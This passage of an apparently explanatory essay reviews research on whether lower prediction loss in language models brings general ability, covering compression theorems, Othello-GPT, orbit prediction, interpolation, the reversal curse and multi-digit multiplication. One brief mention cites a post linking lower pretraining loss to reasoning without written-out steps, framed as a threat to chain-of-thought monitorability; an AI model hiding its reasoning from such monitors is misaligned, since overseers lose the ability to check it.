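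Models that needed fewer bits per character had higher average scores. The correlation was about −0.95 in each area, so a straight line accounts for about 90% of the variation. The relationship held across models from different companies with different training data and designs. This strongly supports the ability premise, the claim that lower loss brings more ability.

The study by Huang and colleagues can't show that better compression causes the higher scores. Larger models with more and better training data would tend to do well on both measures, just as older children tend to have both larger feet and better reading skills. The study also defines intelligence as the average benchmark score, which Chollet disputes because he thinks stored templates can produce high scores. Huang and colleagues left models with further training out of the main comparison, on the grounds that these no longer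 predict arbitrary text. The linear relationship they found therefore doesn't cover the large gap in ability between GPT-4o and o3, which had nearly equal pretraining loss.

draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, narrows down which abilities go with loss. The post collects evidence that a lower pretraining loss reliably goes with more ability to solve problems without writing out any reasoning, even after further training. That makes sense, because a pretrained model also has to predict each token without first writing notes.

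### Turning a compressor back into a predictor

A good predictor always yields a good compressor. Delétang and colleagues used gzip to test whether the reverse is also true. They compressed a passage with each possible next symbol added, and gave a higher probability to the symbols that made the file shorter. The text they generated this way was poor.

Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026), in *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression*, proved when a compressor can be converted into a predictor. The compressor has to be monotone, meaning that if one text comes before another in dictionary order, its code does too. Arithmetic coding has this property. If a monotone compressor's decoder is fed random bits, a text with an n-bit code comes out with a probability of at least 2 to the power −n, which is one in eight for a three-bit code. Because the compressor preserves order, all the random strings that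 produce texts with the same opening lie next to each other. A quick search finds both ends of that block, and its length gives the probability of the opening. Dividing the probability of the opening plus one more token by the probability of the opening alone gives the probability of that token coming next. The resulting predictor's loss on a whole text is no worse than the compressor's average code length. Converting a predictor into a compressor with arithmetic coding adds at most two bits.

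Without the ordering condition, the equivalence can fail completely. A message might start with a long scrambled sequence, computed from a short random key, and end with the key itself. A compressor that reads the whole message can compress it perfectly by storing only the key and recomputing the rest. To a predictor reading from left to right, everything before the key looks like random noise. Mazor and colleagues proved that such cases exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Most cryptographers believe one-way functions exist.

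The slogan "compression is intelligence" is too broad, because a perfect compressor may be useless for predicting what comes next. Language models are monotone compressors, and for them compressing well is equivalent to predicting well. But this equivalence is between code length and loss, and it does not show whether a model with low loss has found the process that produced the data.

### Othello and the orbits of planets

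Researchers can test that directly by training a model on data from a process they already know. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) describes a small language model, Othello-GPT, trained on lists of moves from millions of randomly generated legal games of the board game Othello. The model never saw a board or any rules, but it learned to predict moves that were almost always legal. Memorized games can't explain this, because the researchers also chose one of the four possible opening moves, removed every game that began with it, and trained a new model, which still made almost no illegal predictions in games with that opening.

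They then looked for a representation of the board inside the network. A probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activity, identified the state of a square with an error rate of 1.7%. To check that the model used this information, they changed the activity so that a piece appeared to be the other color. The model's predictions shifted to moves that would be legal on the altered board, even when no real game could lead to that board. This is the best evidence in this section that prediction can produce a working description of the process behind the data.

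Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, got a different result when they trained a model on the positions of planets in solar systems simulated with Newton's law of gravity. The model learned to predict new orbits almost perfectly. They then gave it a little extra training to predict the force on a planet, and searched for a formula that matched its predictions. If the model had organized its knowledge around Newton's law, the search should have recovered that law. Instead, the formulas were nonsense and changed with the sample of solar systems. Leading chatbots of 2025, which can all recite Newton's law, also failed to apply it when they had to extend a short list of forces.

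This is a serious problem for the second and third steps of the case for compression as intelligence. One law of gravity covers every solar system, so it should be part of the shortest description, yet training produced something else that predicted just as well. Predicting positions doesn't require knowing the forces, though. Kepler described planetary orbits accurately decades before Newton explained them, and it would be odd to say that Kepler understood nothing.

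The Othello and orbit results are also more alike than they look. Vafa and colleagues tested Othello models by training them to reconstruct the board. When the models got the board wrong, they often produced one with the same legal next moves as the true board. A model seems to keep the distinctions that affect its next prediction and may lose others. In Othello, nearly every piece eventually affects which moves are legal, so a model has to track most of the board to predict them. The orbit model could make its predictions without learning the law of gravity. How much of the underlying process a model recovers would then depend on how much the prediction task requires, and nobody knows how much predicting ordinary text requires.

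### Falling loss on private code

OpenAI's published losses on its private code measure how well its models predict new text. Cotra and Denain calculated how fast these losses fell. Converted to file sizes, their rates mean that a year of progress saved about 4 kilobytes in encoding a million tokens of this code until February 2026, and about 28 kilobytes after that. Equivalently, the typical probability that a model gave to the correct next token rose by about 2% a year before the change and about 17% a year after it.

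The measurement has weaknesses. OpenAI acknowledges that the set of test code is small. Don't Worry About the Vase also says OpenAI may not have corrected for a change, introduced with GPT-4o, in how its models split text into tokens. If the newer tokens are longer, each one is harder to predict, and the earlier progress would look slower than it was. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the measurement produced the curve's shape, though the blog doubts this. Anthropic's loss has also fallen over time, according to the curve Kaplan published in December.

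The result is a problem for the blurred-copy argument, because a sharper copy of the training text doesn't by itself make other text more predictable. The model must have learned something that applies to other text, such as how programmers structure code or what a function is likely to do. Chiang's defenders can reply that private code resembles public code, so a better record of common patterns would lower the loss on both. That reply is reasonable, but it concedes much of the argument, because a record of patterns that helps predict unseen programs is already a form of generalization.

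Pachocki regards better compression as the main source of progress in AI, and the new data fits that view only in part. If compression simply were intelligence, its sevenfold acceleration should have appeared in capability too, but two broad indices of capability show no matching break in their trends. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a hypothesis from researchers at the evaluation group METR that could explain the gap, which is that models differ in how well they use many output tokens. Loss measures a single prediction, while most capability tests let a model work through a problem at length. If the hypothesis is correct, a model can get much better at predicting the next token without improving at the same rate on long pieces of work, and forecasters can't simply use the slope of the loss curve to predict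 dangerous ability.

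## Interpolation: three meanings and what each would limit

The reply that private code resembles public code is already a claim about interpolation. It says that the new programs lie so close to old ones that a model only has to fill in the gaps. Critics who say that models "only interpolate" seldom specify what they mean by close or between, and there are at least three possibilities:

| Sense | A new case counts as interpolation if | A model that only interpolates would fail at |
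|---|---|---|
| Geometric | it is a weighted average of training examples | nearly every new photograph or sentence |
| Manifold | it lies on a smooth surface that the network has fitted to its training examples, with some of them nearby | inputs far from any example, and procedures in which a tiny change to the input alters the whole output |
| Distributional | the task is of a kind that appeared in training | kinds of task that did not appear |

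### Points inside the convex hull

The convex hull of a set of points is the set of all their weighted averages. For points on a line, it is the stretch from the lowest to the highest. For nails in a board, it is everything inside a rubber band stretched around them. An image stored as a list of numbers is also a point, in a space with one dimension for each number.

*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) argues that with more than about 100 dimensions, a new point almost never falls inside the convex hull of the training data. A point is outside the hull if it is more extreme than every training point in even one direction, and a high-dimensional space has an enormous number of directions. Random points also tend to lie near the edge. In a 100-dimensional ball, only about one point in 38,000 is more than a tenth of the way from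 the surface to the center.

They cite a 1988 theorem by Bárány and Füredi about points drawn evenly from a ball with d dimensions. As they state it, a new point is likely to fall inside the hull only if the number of training points exceeds

$$N = \frac{2^{d/2}}{d}$$

*Random Volumes in d-dimensional Polytopes* (Frieze, Pegden and Tkocz, 2020) quotes a 2007 theorem that the hull needs roughly d to the power d/2 points to fill most of the ball. For d = 100 that is 10^100, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The 1988 theorem's figure for d = 100, about 11 trillion points (2^50 / 100), is far too low for this purpose, because that theorem concerns whether any of the N points lies inside the hull of the others. With 11 trillion points, probably none does. Both theorems describe the limit as d grows, so these figures are rough, but replacing 11 trillion with 10^100 only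 strengthens the conclusion.

Real images don't fill a ball evenly, so Balestriero and colleagues also checked three image collections. They used a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, to turn each image into 512 numbers. They then kept 10, 20 or 30 of those numbers at random, and counted how many test images fell inside the hull of the training images:

| Collection | 10 numbers | 20 numbers | 30 numbers |
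|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR (small photographs) | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet | 90% | 26% | 1% |

Keeping more numbers can only move points out of the hull, so with all 512 the share of points inside it would be close to zero. Image classifiers still label such pictures accurately, so they routinely succeed outside the hull. This is less impressive than it sounds, because even an ordinary new photo of a dog is outside the hull.

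The result also depends on which numbers describe the image. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, compressed the activity of a network's last hidden layer to the few dimensions that mattered. Most test samples did lie inside the hull in that smaller space, and better models needed fewer dimensions. But a sample's closeness to the training data predicted accuracy better than whether it was inside the hull.

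### Curve fitting on a manifold

Chollet uses "interpolation" to mean something more like closeness. Suppose all the training points lie on a circle. A new point on the circle is always outside their hull, because the hull's edges run straight between neighboring training points, but someone walking around the circle would pass the new point between two old ones. A circle is a simple manifold, a shape that looks flat up close even if it curves through a larger space.

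Chollet's textbook, *Deep Learning with Python*, uses the example of handwritten digits stored as 28-by-28 grids of brightness values. There are 256 to the power 784 possible grids, and hardly any of them look like digits. But those that do form a connected set, or manifold, so one digit can turn into another through small changes that each give a digit-like shape. Averaging two digits pixel by pixel usually doesn't give a digit, because the average falls outside the manifold.

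On this account, a neural network is a smooth curve with many adjustable parameters, and training gradually bends it until it roughly follows the manifold. The network can then handle a new digit by its position among the training digits. This works only if the training examples cover the manifold densely, and it stops working as inputs move away from them. Chollet calls this local generalization. A network would need thousands or millions of trial launches to land a rocket on the moon, for example, whereas people can work out a launch from physics and succeed within a few attempts.

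The account also explains why discrete algorithms should be hard to learn. When a function is smooth, a small enough change to its input makes only a small change to its output. But in addition, changing one written digit can change every digit of the answer. For example, 4,999 + 5,000 is 9,999, but 4,999 + 5,001 is 10,000. A curve that fits many such jumps can still get the next one wrong. Chollet's other example is sorting. With a lot of data, a network can learn to sort five numbers with occasional mistakes, but it needs retraining to sort ten, while a few lines of ordinary code can sort a list of any length.

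This shows only that discrete algorithms fit badly into a smooth surface. Chollet concedes that such a surface can contain them, just as a polynomial with enough coefficients can pass through any set of points. The small models that learned division modulo a prime had learned an exact discrete rule, although only for a fixed range of numbers. The argument also applies only to a single pass through the network. Chollet grants that networks that repeat the same step in a loop are slightly less limited, and a chain of thought creates a loop too, because each token the model writes becomes part of its next input. Controlled tests of chain of thought can measure how much that adds.

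Language may not form the smooth manifold that Chollet believes it does. *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* (2025) applies a statistical test to the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside four language models. In all four, the test rejected the hypothesis that these representations form a smooth surface around some tokens. This result concerns single tokens, not whole passages, but it makes it harder to explain a chatbot's successes as smooth interpolation over text.

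### Lines, waves and their averages

The distributional sense needs no geometry, but it requires knowing what was in the training data, and outsiders can't inspect the data behind commercial models. In *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023) avoided this problem by generating all the data themselves. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on pairs of numbers instead of text. Each sequence listed inputs and outputs of one hidden function, and the model had to predict the output for the next input.

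One model with 9.5 million parameters was trained on an even mix of two families of linear functions. In one family all 20 inputs affected the output, and in the other only two did. Given 16 examples of a function, the model predicted about as well as models trained only on that function's family, even though it had to infer the family from the examples. The models trained on one family did badly on the other.

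Another model was trained on straight lines and waves. It could fit either, but when the examples came from a weighted average of a line and a wave, its predictions were erratic unless the line or the wave had most of the weight. A weighted average counts as interpolation in the geometric sense, but in another sense the task was out of distribution.

Later experiments reproduced the failure. *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that a model given examples of an unfamiliar function behaved as if it had picked a type of function from its training and adjusted it to fit those examples.

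But the failure was fairly easy to reduce. In *Understanding the Generalization of In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained one model on five separate waves and a second on four of those waves plus weighted averages of one pair of them. They then tested both models on averages of all four shared waves, a combination neither had seen. After more than 30 examples, the first model's mean squared error was 0.184, about half that of random guessing, and the second's was 0.0007. The second model did better on five of the six combinations that were new to both. When the waves were multiplied instead of averaged, training on one combination helped less, cutting the average error by a little over half.

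Variety in the training tasks can have a similar effect. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) reports that transformers trained on only part of a space of linear functions switched to a solution that worked for the whole space once their training tasks were diverse enough.

The 2023 result is therefore evidence about what those models were trained on, but only weak evidence that transformers have a fixed limit. Yadlowsky and colleagues were cautious about applying it to chatbots, because it is unclear what a family of tasks, or an average of two families, would be in ordinary language. Training on a lot of text may not solve the problem, though. Zhang and colleagues found that Llama 3, a language model pretrained on a vast amount of text, also struggled with combinations of functions after further training on single functions only.

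### How performance follows frequency

A concept can also be present in the training data but too rare for a model to learn it well. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, studied 34 models that either match images with captions or generate images. Many people credited such models with recognizing things they had not trained on. For 4,029 concepts, the researchers counted the training examples in which both the image and the caption contained the concept, then compared the counts with the models' scores. The relationship was roughly

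$$\text{score} \approx a + b \log_{10} n$$

where n is the number of examples and a and b are constants for a given model and test. If going from 1,000 to 10,000 pictures of a bird adds 10 points of accuracy (numbers chosen for illustration), the next 10 points take another 90,000 pictures, and the 10 after that another 900,000.

The pattern held after the researchers took a set of 200 million training images and removed the 50 million most similar to the tests. It also held for models trained entirely on synthetic images. They then built a test from 290 of the rarest concepts, such as the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. Models scored up to 20 percentage points lower on it than on ImageNet. The gap narrowed among more capable models, where each extra point on ImageNet came with about 1.6 extra points on the rare concepts.

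Frequency may not account for the whole difference, since a wormsnake may be harder to recognize than a hat. These are also image models from 2024 or earlier, although Udandarao and colleagues point to similar frequency effects when language models answer factual questions and do arithmetic. The finding is compatible with the scaling laws, which also have diminishing returns. But it suggests that skills rarely described in the training data will improve late, unless developers deliberately collect examples of them.

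### Making the claim testable

The claim that models only interpolate is false in the strict geometric sense, since classifiers routinely succeed on inputs outside the convex hull of their training data. In the loosest sense nothing could refute it, because a critic can respond to any success by saying that something similar must have been in the training data. Chollet came close to this in his reply about Gemini and the rare language.

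Chollet's "kaleidoscope hypothesis" further weakens the loose version. It holds that everything people encounter recombines a fairly small number of "atoms of meaning", so nothing is entirely new. If so, every human achievement is also interpolation in the loosest sense, and the word no longer distinguishes people from models. Chollet thinks the difference is how efficiently people recombine these pieces on the spot, which is a more useful claim because researchers can test it.

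A testable version of the claim must state in advance what the training data contained, how the new task differs from it, and how far scores should fall. "A model trained to add numbers of up to five digits will get fewer than 10% of ten-digit additions right" is testable, but "models can't handle real novelty" isn't. The claim must also specify the kind of system, because a network that answers in one pass may do much worse than the same network with a chain of thought or a calculator. Chollet adds that the tasks should be impossible for the developers to have anticipated.

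In a 2017 post on The Keras Blog, *The limitations of deep learning*, Chollet argued that no amount of training data would enable deep learning models to write programs, apply the scientific method or make long-term plans. Language models now write working software and have produced new mathematical proofs, so this was wrong as a forecast about the field.

Chollet defends the 2017 claim by saying that the systems have changed. The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* reports his view that 2024 brought a shift to test-time adaptation, in which a system searches for a solution or adjusts its own parameters while working on a problem. On this view, the 2017 claim was about static models and may still be true of them. This defense of the theory is reasonable, but it offers little reassurance about danger, because developers found a way past the limit within seven years.

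### Training on nearly everything

Even if models can do only the kinds of task found in training, that may not limit them much when the training data covers most of what people have written down. Chollet argues that developers can produce skill at any fixed task by supplying enough data. With nearly unlimited examples, even a program that just looks up the most similar past example could play video games at a superhuman level.

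Training data contains fewer examples of many concepts than its size suggests, though. Udandarao and colleagues found that more than two-thirds of the concepts they studied were extremely rare. The same concepts tended to be rare in every dataset they compared, with correlations between 0.63 and 0.97, so adding another web crawl mostly adds examples of concepts that are already common.

Combinations are a bigger problem. Suppose all human work drew on just 1,000 basic skills. There would be about 500,000 pairs of skills but over 8 trillion sets of five. A corpus of 15 trillion tokens, like the one used to train the 8-billion-parameter model discussed earlier, has fewer than two tokens for each set of five. No model can have seen most combinations, so how much staying "within the distribution" would limit a model depends on whether practice with some combinations carries over to the rest.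 It often did in the wave experiments, but waves are much simpler than most work.

Developers can also extend the training distribution. Chollet says that more than 25,000 people work full time on training data for language models, reviewing failures and writing better answers. He calls this a game of whack-a-mole because each fix leaves the general weakness in place. But this work also means that a gap in the training data may last only until someone has a reason to fill it. Gaps should close slowly where examples are scarce or expensive, and quickly in programming, where examples are plentiful and a computer can check many of the answers.

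## The reversal curse: facts learned in one direction only

In 2023, GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but failed to name Tom Cruise when asked for Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) named this failure. A model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" does not learn to produce A when a question starts from B, so training data can have a gap simply because it gives two names in only one order. Many people have taken this as a sign that language models memorize individual facts and don't learn the rules that connect them.

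### Invented celebrities and real parents

To make sure no model already knew the facts, Berglund and colleagues had GPT-4 invent celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". They then fine-tuned GPT-3, which means they trained the pretrained model further on a small dataset. For 30 celebrities the name always came before the description, and for another 30 it always came after. A third group of 30 appeared in both orders, so that the models could learn that such facts can be reversed. With 30 paraphrases of each fact in each order used, the dataset had 3,600 short documents.

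The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, scored as follows on new questions:

| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |

The 50% is partly due to strict scoring, since a description is harder to reproduce word for word than a name. The probabilities are more revealing than the zeros because they would show even slight learning in the reverse direction. Given a description, the models gave the correct name no more probability than a random name from the dataset. The smaller GPT-3 models and a Llama model with 7 billion parameters failed too, and a larger dataset of 40,000 documents didn't help.

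Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 popular celebrities. It was right 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. They then gave GPT-4 the parent in each pair and asked for the child, and it named the celebrity at least once in ten attempts for 33% of the pairs. The 33% covers only pairs that GPT-4 had already got right in the first direction, though it is often quoted alongside the 79%. Berglund and colleagues call this result tentative, because they didn't know what was in GPT-4's training data and OpenAI may have trained it to withhold information about private individuals. Llama-1 models without any such training had the same weakness.

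### The same fact in a prompt

The argument for memorization is that anyone who understands the statement "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" also knows that the director of "A Journey Through Time" is Daphne Barrington. A model that gets the first statement right but does no better than chance on the second therefore seems to have stored a sequence of words rather than a fact.

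*Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules* (2025) objects that people can seldom swap the two sides of an everyday sentence without changing its meaning. Someone who compares mental illness to physical illness, for instance, is making a different point from someone who compares physical illness to mental illness. Ordinary text therefore gives a model evidence that "is" doesn't work like an equals sign. This would explain why training on a statement raised the probability of its reverse only slightly, but Berglund and colleagues found no rise at all.

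A better reply is that the same models easily reverse a fact when it is in the prompt. Berglund and colleagues included each statement in the prompt and asked GPT-3 models for the reverse. Nearly every model scored 100%, and the smallest, with 350 million parameters, scored at least 96.7%.

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, made the comparison more systematic. They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the invented celebrities either through fine-tuning, which changed the model's parameters (its weights), or through in-context learning, which left the weights alone and put the whole dataset in the prompt. The model then had to pick the right name from four. With the dataset in the prompt it was almost always right. After fine-tuning it scored close to zero, below the 25% expected from guessing, because it always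 favored names that had appeared as answers in training.

So the model has a general rule for reversing a statement, and can apply it to statements about people it has never encountered, but not to facts that are only in its weights. This is strong evidence that models have more than stored strings, but it doesn't show how useful the stored facts are.

Lampinen and colleagues also found an exception. They built a hierarchy of categories, like the one in which eagles are birds and birds are animals, but with invented words. Fine-tuning alone then gave better-than-chance results on reversals. A model that has read "birds include eagles" may be able to infer "eagles are a type of bird" if it has also read that eagles have wings, but it has no related facts to help it reverse an isolated fact about an invented film director.

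### Why the reverse weights stay at zero

*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves how the curse arises in a very simple transformer with one layer. Suppose the training data says only that Alice's husband is Bob and Carol's husband is Dan. The model receives a person and a relation, and scores every person as a possible answer. Each score is, up to a constant factor, the sum of two weights, one linking the possible answer to the person in the question and one linking it to the relation. The model represents "wife of" as the exact opposite of "husband of", so it doesn't have to learn that the two relations are inverses.

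Many sets of weights would fit the two facts. Ma and colleagues use an earlier result about which one gradient descent, the standard training procedure, moves toward in this model. It is the smallest set, by a measure called the nuclear norm, that still puts each right answer a fixed margin ahead of every wrong one. For two couples, the solution in their proof works out to these weights:

| Possible answer | Alice in the question | Carol in the question | Bob in the question | Dan in the question |
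|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0 | 0 |
| Carol | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0 | 0 |
| Bob | 0.58 | −0.42 | 0 | 0 |
| Dan | −0.42 | 0.58 | 0 | 0 |

"Husband of" adds 0.17 to the scores of both men and subtracts 0.17 from those of both women. When the model is asked who Alice's husband is, Bob scores 0.58 + 0.17 = 0.75 and everyone else scores −0.25, so the correct answer wins by a margin of 1. "Wife of" has the opposite effect. When the model is asked who Bob's wife is, both women score 0.17 and both men score −0.17, so the model ranks the women above the men but doesn't favor Alice over Carol.

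The weights needed to answer a question about Bob, in the top right of the table, are all zero. Training never includes such a question, so reducing the training error never requires weights in Bob's column, and the smallest solution leaves them at zero. Berglund and colleagues had guessed at a similar explanation, calling each training step "myopic" because it improves the prediction of B from A regardless of its effect on later questions that start from B.

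The theorem assumes one layer, fixed attention and single-token names, so it doesn't prove that GPT-4 fails for this reason. It does show that a model can learn its training facts perfectly, learn what the relation means, and still be unable to reverse the facts. Berglund and colleagues cite some supporting evidence from large models, in which editing a stored fact changed the model's answers in one direction only.

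### Word order, names and masks

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, trained small models from scratch on invented families to test whether models fail because of word order or because they never learn what words like "father" and "son" imply about each other. After a model has read "A is the father of B", the question "Who is the son of A?" requires it to know that "son" is the inverse of "father", but keeps A before B. The question "Who is the father of B?" requires no inference, but starts from B. Under good conditions, the models answered more than 95% of the "son" questions correctly, but at best about half of the "father" questions. When the training data gave people's jobs in both orders, the gap nearly disappeared. Word order was therefore the obstacle, which fits the theorem, where the model has the meaning of the relation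 from the start and still fails.

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, trace the problem to how models represent people and things. In one experiment they gave each person and each relation a single symbol of its own instead of a name made of several tokens. They trained standard transformers on many facts in both directions and on others in one direction only. The models learned to reverse the one-way facts, with the correct answer usually at or near the top of their ranking. With ordinary names, this ability broke down. Wang and Sun suggest two reasons:

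- A model represents Mary Stone in one way when it reads the name and in another when it is about to produce it, and nothing ties the two together.
- People with similar names share parts of their representations, so learning about one person disturbs what the model has stored about others.

This is hard to reconcile with the view that left-to-right training makes reversal impossible. It doesn't contradict the theorem, because the theorem's training data contains no two-way facts that could teach a model the general pattern. However, two-way facts aren't always enough, since the third group of celebrities in the original experiment didn't help GPT-3 at all.

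The training objective also matters. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* reported in 2023 that after fine-tuning, GLM, a model trained partly to fill in blanks, answered about 80% of reversed questions correctly, while Llama answered none correctly. Masked diffusion models, which generate text by filling in masked tokens in any order, are also less prone to the curse. The usual explanation is that these models use the words on both sides of a gap.

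Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, point out that this explanation is incomplete. Masking the start of "A is B" teaches a model to recover A when B comes after the gap, but in the reversed question B comes before it. They show that, in a one-layer model, a single weight encodes how strongly B suggests A, regardless of their positions. Position affects only how much the model attends to B. Learning to fill the gap in "A is B" therefore strengthens a weight that the model also uses to answer the reversed question. A left-to-right model doesn't get this training from "A is B", because it only predicts B from A.

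### Remedies that may store a fact twice

The most direct remedy is to train on the text backward as well as forward, which doubles the number of training tokens. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) did this in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, keeping names intact in the reversed text. They argue that ordinary training won't solve the problem even with trillions of tokens, because most facts are rare and many will appear in only one order. Lampinen and colleagues had a model read the training documents in its prompt and write down what followed from them, then added the results to the fine-tuning data. This raised the score on reversed celebrity questions almost to the level of in-context learning.

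Ma and colleagues tried to do without reversed facts. They added statements that carry no information, such as "The name of Bob is Bob", and proved that this makes the missing weights positive in their one-layer model. In a real model with a billion parameters, these plain statements failed, but accuracy on reversed questions rose from zero to about 50% after they rewrote some of them in the form "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice". That sentence makes Alice the answer to a question about a wife, so it comes fairly close to supplying the reversed fact. Accuracy also fell from nearly 100% for one-token names to 10% for three-token names.

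A model that passes the test after such treatment may still lack a unified grasp of the fact. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) studied two kinds of training with masked words that greatly reduce the curse. Models trained in these ways scored 86.4% and 45.0% on reversed questions about the invented celebrities. When training never masked the name those questions ask for, so that the model never had to predict it, both scores fell to 0%.

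Coda-Forno and colleagues then compared the models' internal activity for a fact and for its reverse, and found that the two were far apart. Given the change in activity from one fact to another, a simple linear classifier had trouble detecting whether the second was the reverse of the first. The models seemed to have stored each direction as a separate entry. Coda-Forno and colleagues note that their test could have missed a more complicated, nonlinear link. Their finding agrees with the weights in the table above, where the link from Alice to Bob and the link from Bob to Alice are different numbers that training has to set separately.

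### Newer models

Recent models still show the curse, but it is much milder on real facts. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as stored if the model could complete the original passage. Without reasoning, 12 of the 13 models did worse on reversed questions. GPT-5, for example, recalled 82.9% of its stored facts when the question followed the order of the article and 74% when the question reversed it. Letting the model reason first shrank this gap from nine percentage points to two.

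In multiple-choice form, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models know the connection in both directions and merely have trouble recalling it. This may overstate what the models know, because a model can answer a reversed multiple-choice question by using the fact in the direction it learned. If asked which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, with Oasis among the options, it can start from Oasis and recall where the band first played, without having stored a link from the club to the band.

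These facts may well also appear in both orders somewhere in the training data, which would hide the curse without removing it. A cleaner test needs new facts, and Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) ran one on Gemini 2.5 Flash with the invented celebrities in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model failed on reversed questions even with 16 attempts. Using reinforcement learning to train it to reason before answering helped somewhat. When asked who swam with the mythical Kraken, the model went through one celebrity after another, recalling facts in the direction it had learned them, until one matched. This works only if the model produces the right name and checks it correctly, so success on the first attempt remained rare and in-context learning was still far better.

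### A limit on storage or a lack of generality

People also find recall harder in reverse. Most say the alphabet much more slowly backward than forward, and Berglund and colleagues cite several psychological studies with similar results. Calderon and colleagues add that people often recognize a name they couldn't produce. But Berglund and colleagues know of no human case as extreme as the one they found in models, where training on 30 paraphrases of a fact in one direction didn't improve recall in the other at all. The human comparison shows that one-way recall is compatible with general intelligence, but not that the models' failure is normal.

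The evidence points mainly to a limit on how gradient training stores facts. A model that couldn't reverse facts in general would also fail when the fact was in its prompt, and even the smallest GPT-3 succeeded at that. The limit still makes models less general. Much of an expert's skill lies in noticing that something learned years ago, in another context, bears on the current problem. A model that can recall facts only from certain starting points will miss some of these connections, and nothing in its prompt will indicate what it missed.

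This means that more parameters alone may not be enough for the generality premise to hold. In the original experiment, the reverse score stayed at zero for models from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. But the premise concerns what whole systems can do, and a system that can search the web or its own files can bring the missing fact into its prompt, where the curse doesn't apply. The limit matters most when no person or model can identify which fact to look up.

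## Multiplication and puzzles: failures at combining known steps

A model may have every fact it needs and still fail to combine them. In 2023, GPT-4 could add and multiply single digits, but it correctly multiplied two three-digit numbers only 59% of the time. Such failures matter for the generality premise because many unfamiliar tasks consist of familiar steps in a new arrangement.

### The graph of a multiplication

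Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, drew such tasks as computation graphs. Each node in the graph is a number, and arrows lead to it from the numbers it depends on. For 7 × 49, long multiplication gives these nodes:

| Number | Where it comes from | Layer |
|---|---|---|
| 7, 4 and 9 | the question | 0 |
| 63 | 7 × 9 | 1 |
| 28 | 7 × 4 | 1 |
| 3 | last digit of 63 | 2 |
| 6 | carry from 63 | 2 |
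| 34 | 28 + 6 | 3 |
| 343 | 34 followed by 3 | 4 |

A node's layer is the length of the longest path to it from the question, so this graph is four layers deep. Multiplying two three-digit numbers takes nine one-digit products, and multiplying two four-digit numbers takes 16. The number of additions and carries also grows.

Dziri and colleagues tested multiplication of numbers with up to five digits. Accuracy fell from nearly perfect on the smallest problems to nearly zero on the largest. They then fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million products of up to three digits by three or four digits by two. It then solved almost all new problems of the sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones. Training it on worked solutions instead of bare answers gave the same pattern. They also spent about $90,000 training the model long after it had stopped improving, to see whether it would grok the general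 rule as small models do with modular division, but it didn't.

Dziri and colleagues looked for the source of the correct answers by checking how often each piece of a problem's graph had appeared in training. For example, a model trained on 7 × 39 has already seen the step in 7 × 49 that multiplies 7 by 9 to get 63 and carries the 6. The pieces of problems the model got right had appeared in training much more often than the pieces of problems it got wrong. They conclude that the models match pieces of computation they have seen and don't apply a general method. The evidence is a correlation, but it is hard to reconcile with the model having learned long multiplication, because that method should work equally well on pieces the model has never seen.

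The written steps were also a poor guide to how the model reached its answers. When training included no four-digit by two-digit problems, 82.3% of the model's correct answers to such problems followed working with at least one error.

### How errors compound

Dziri and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect failure on long problems. If a model gets each step right with probability 0.99, and one mistake ruins the answer, its chance of solving a 100-step problem is 0.99^100, or about 37%. Its chance of solving a 200-step problem is about 13%.

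Their proof for a repeated step allows for some recovery. Let ε be the chance of a mistake at each step, and let c be the chance that a model with a wrong intermediate value gets back to the right one at the next step. The probability of being right after n steps is then

$$s_n = (1-\varepsilon)\,s_{n-1} + c\,(1-s_{n-1})$$

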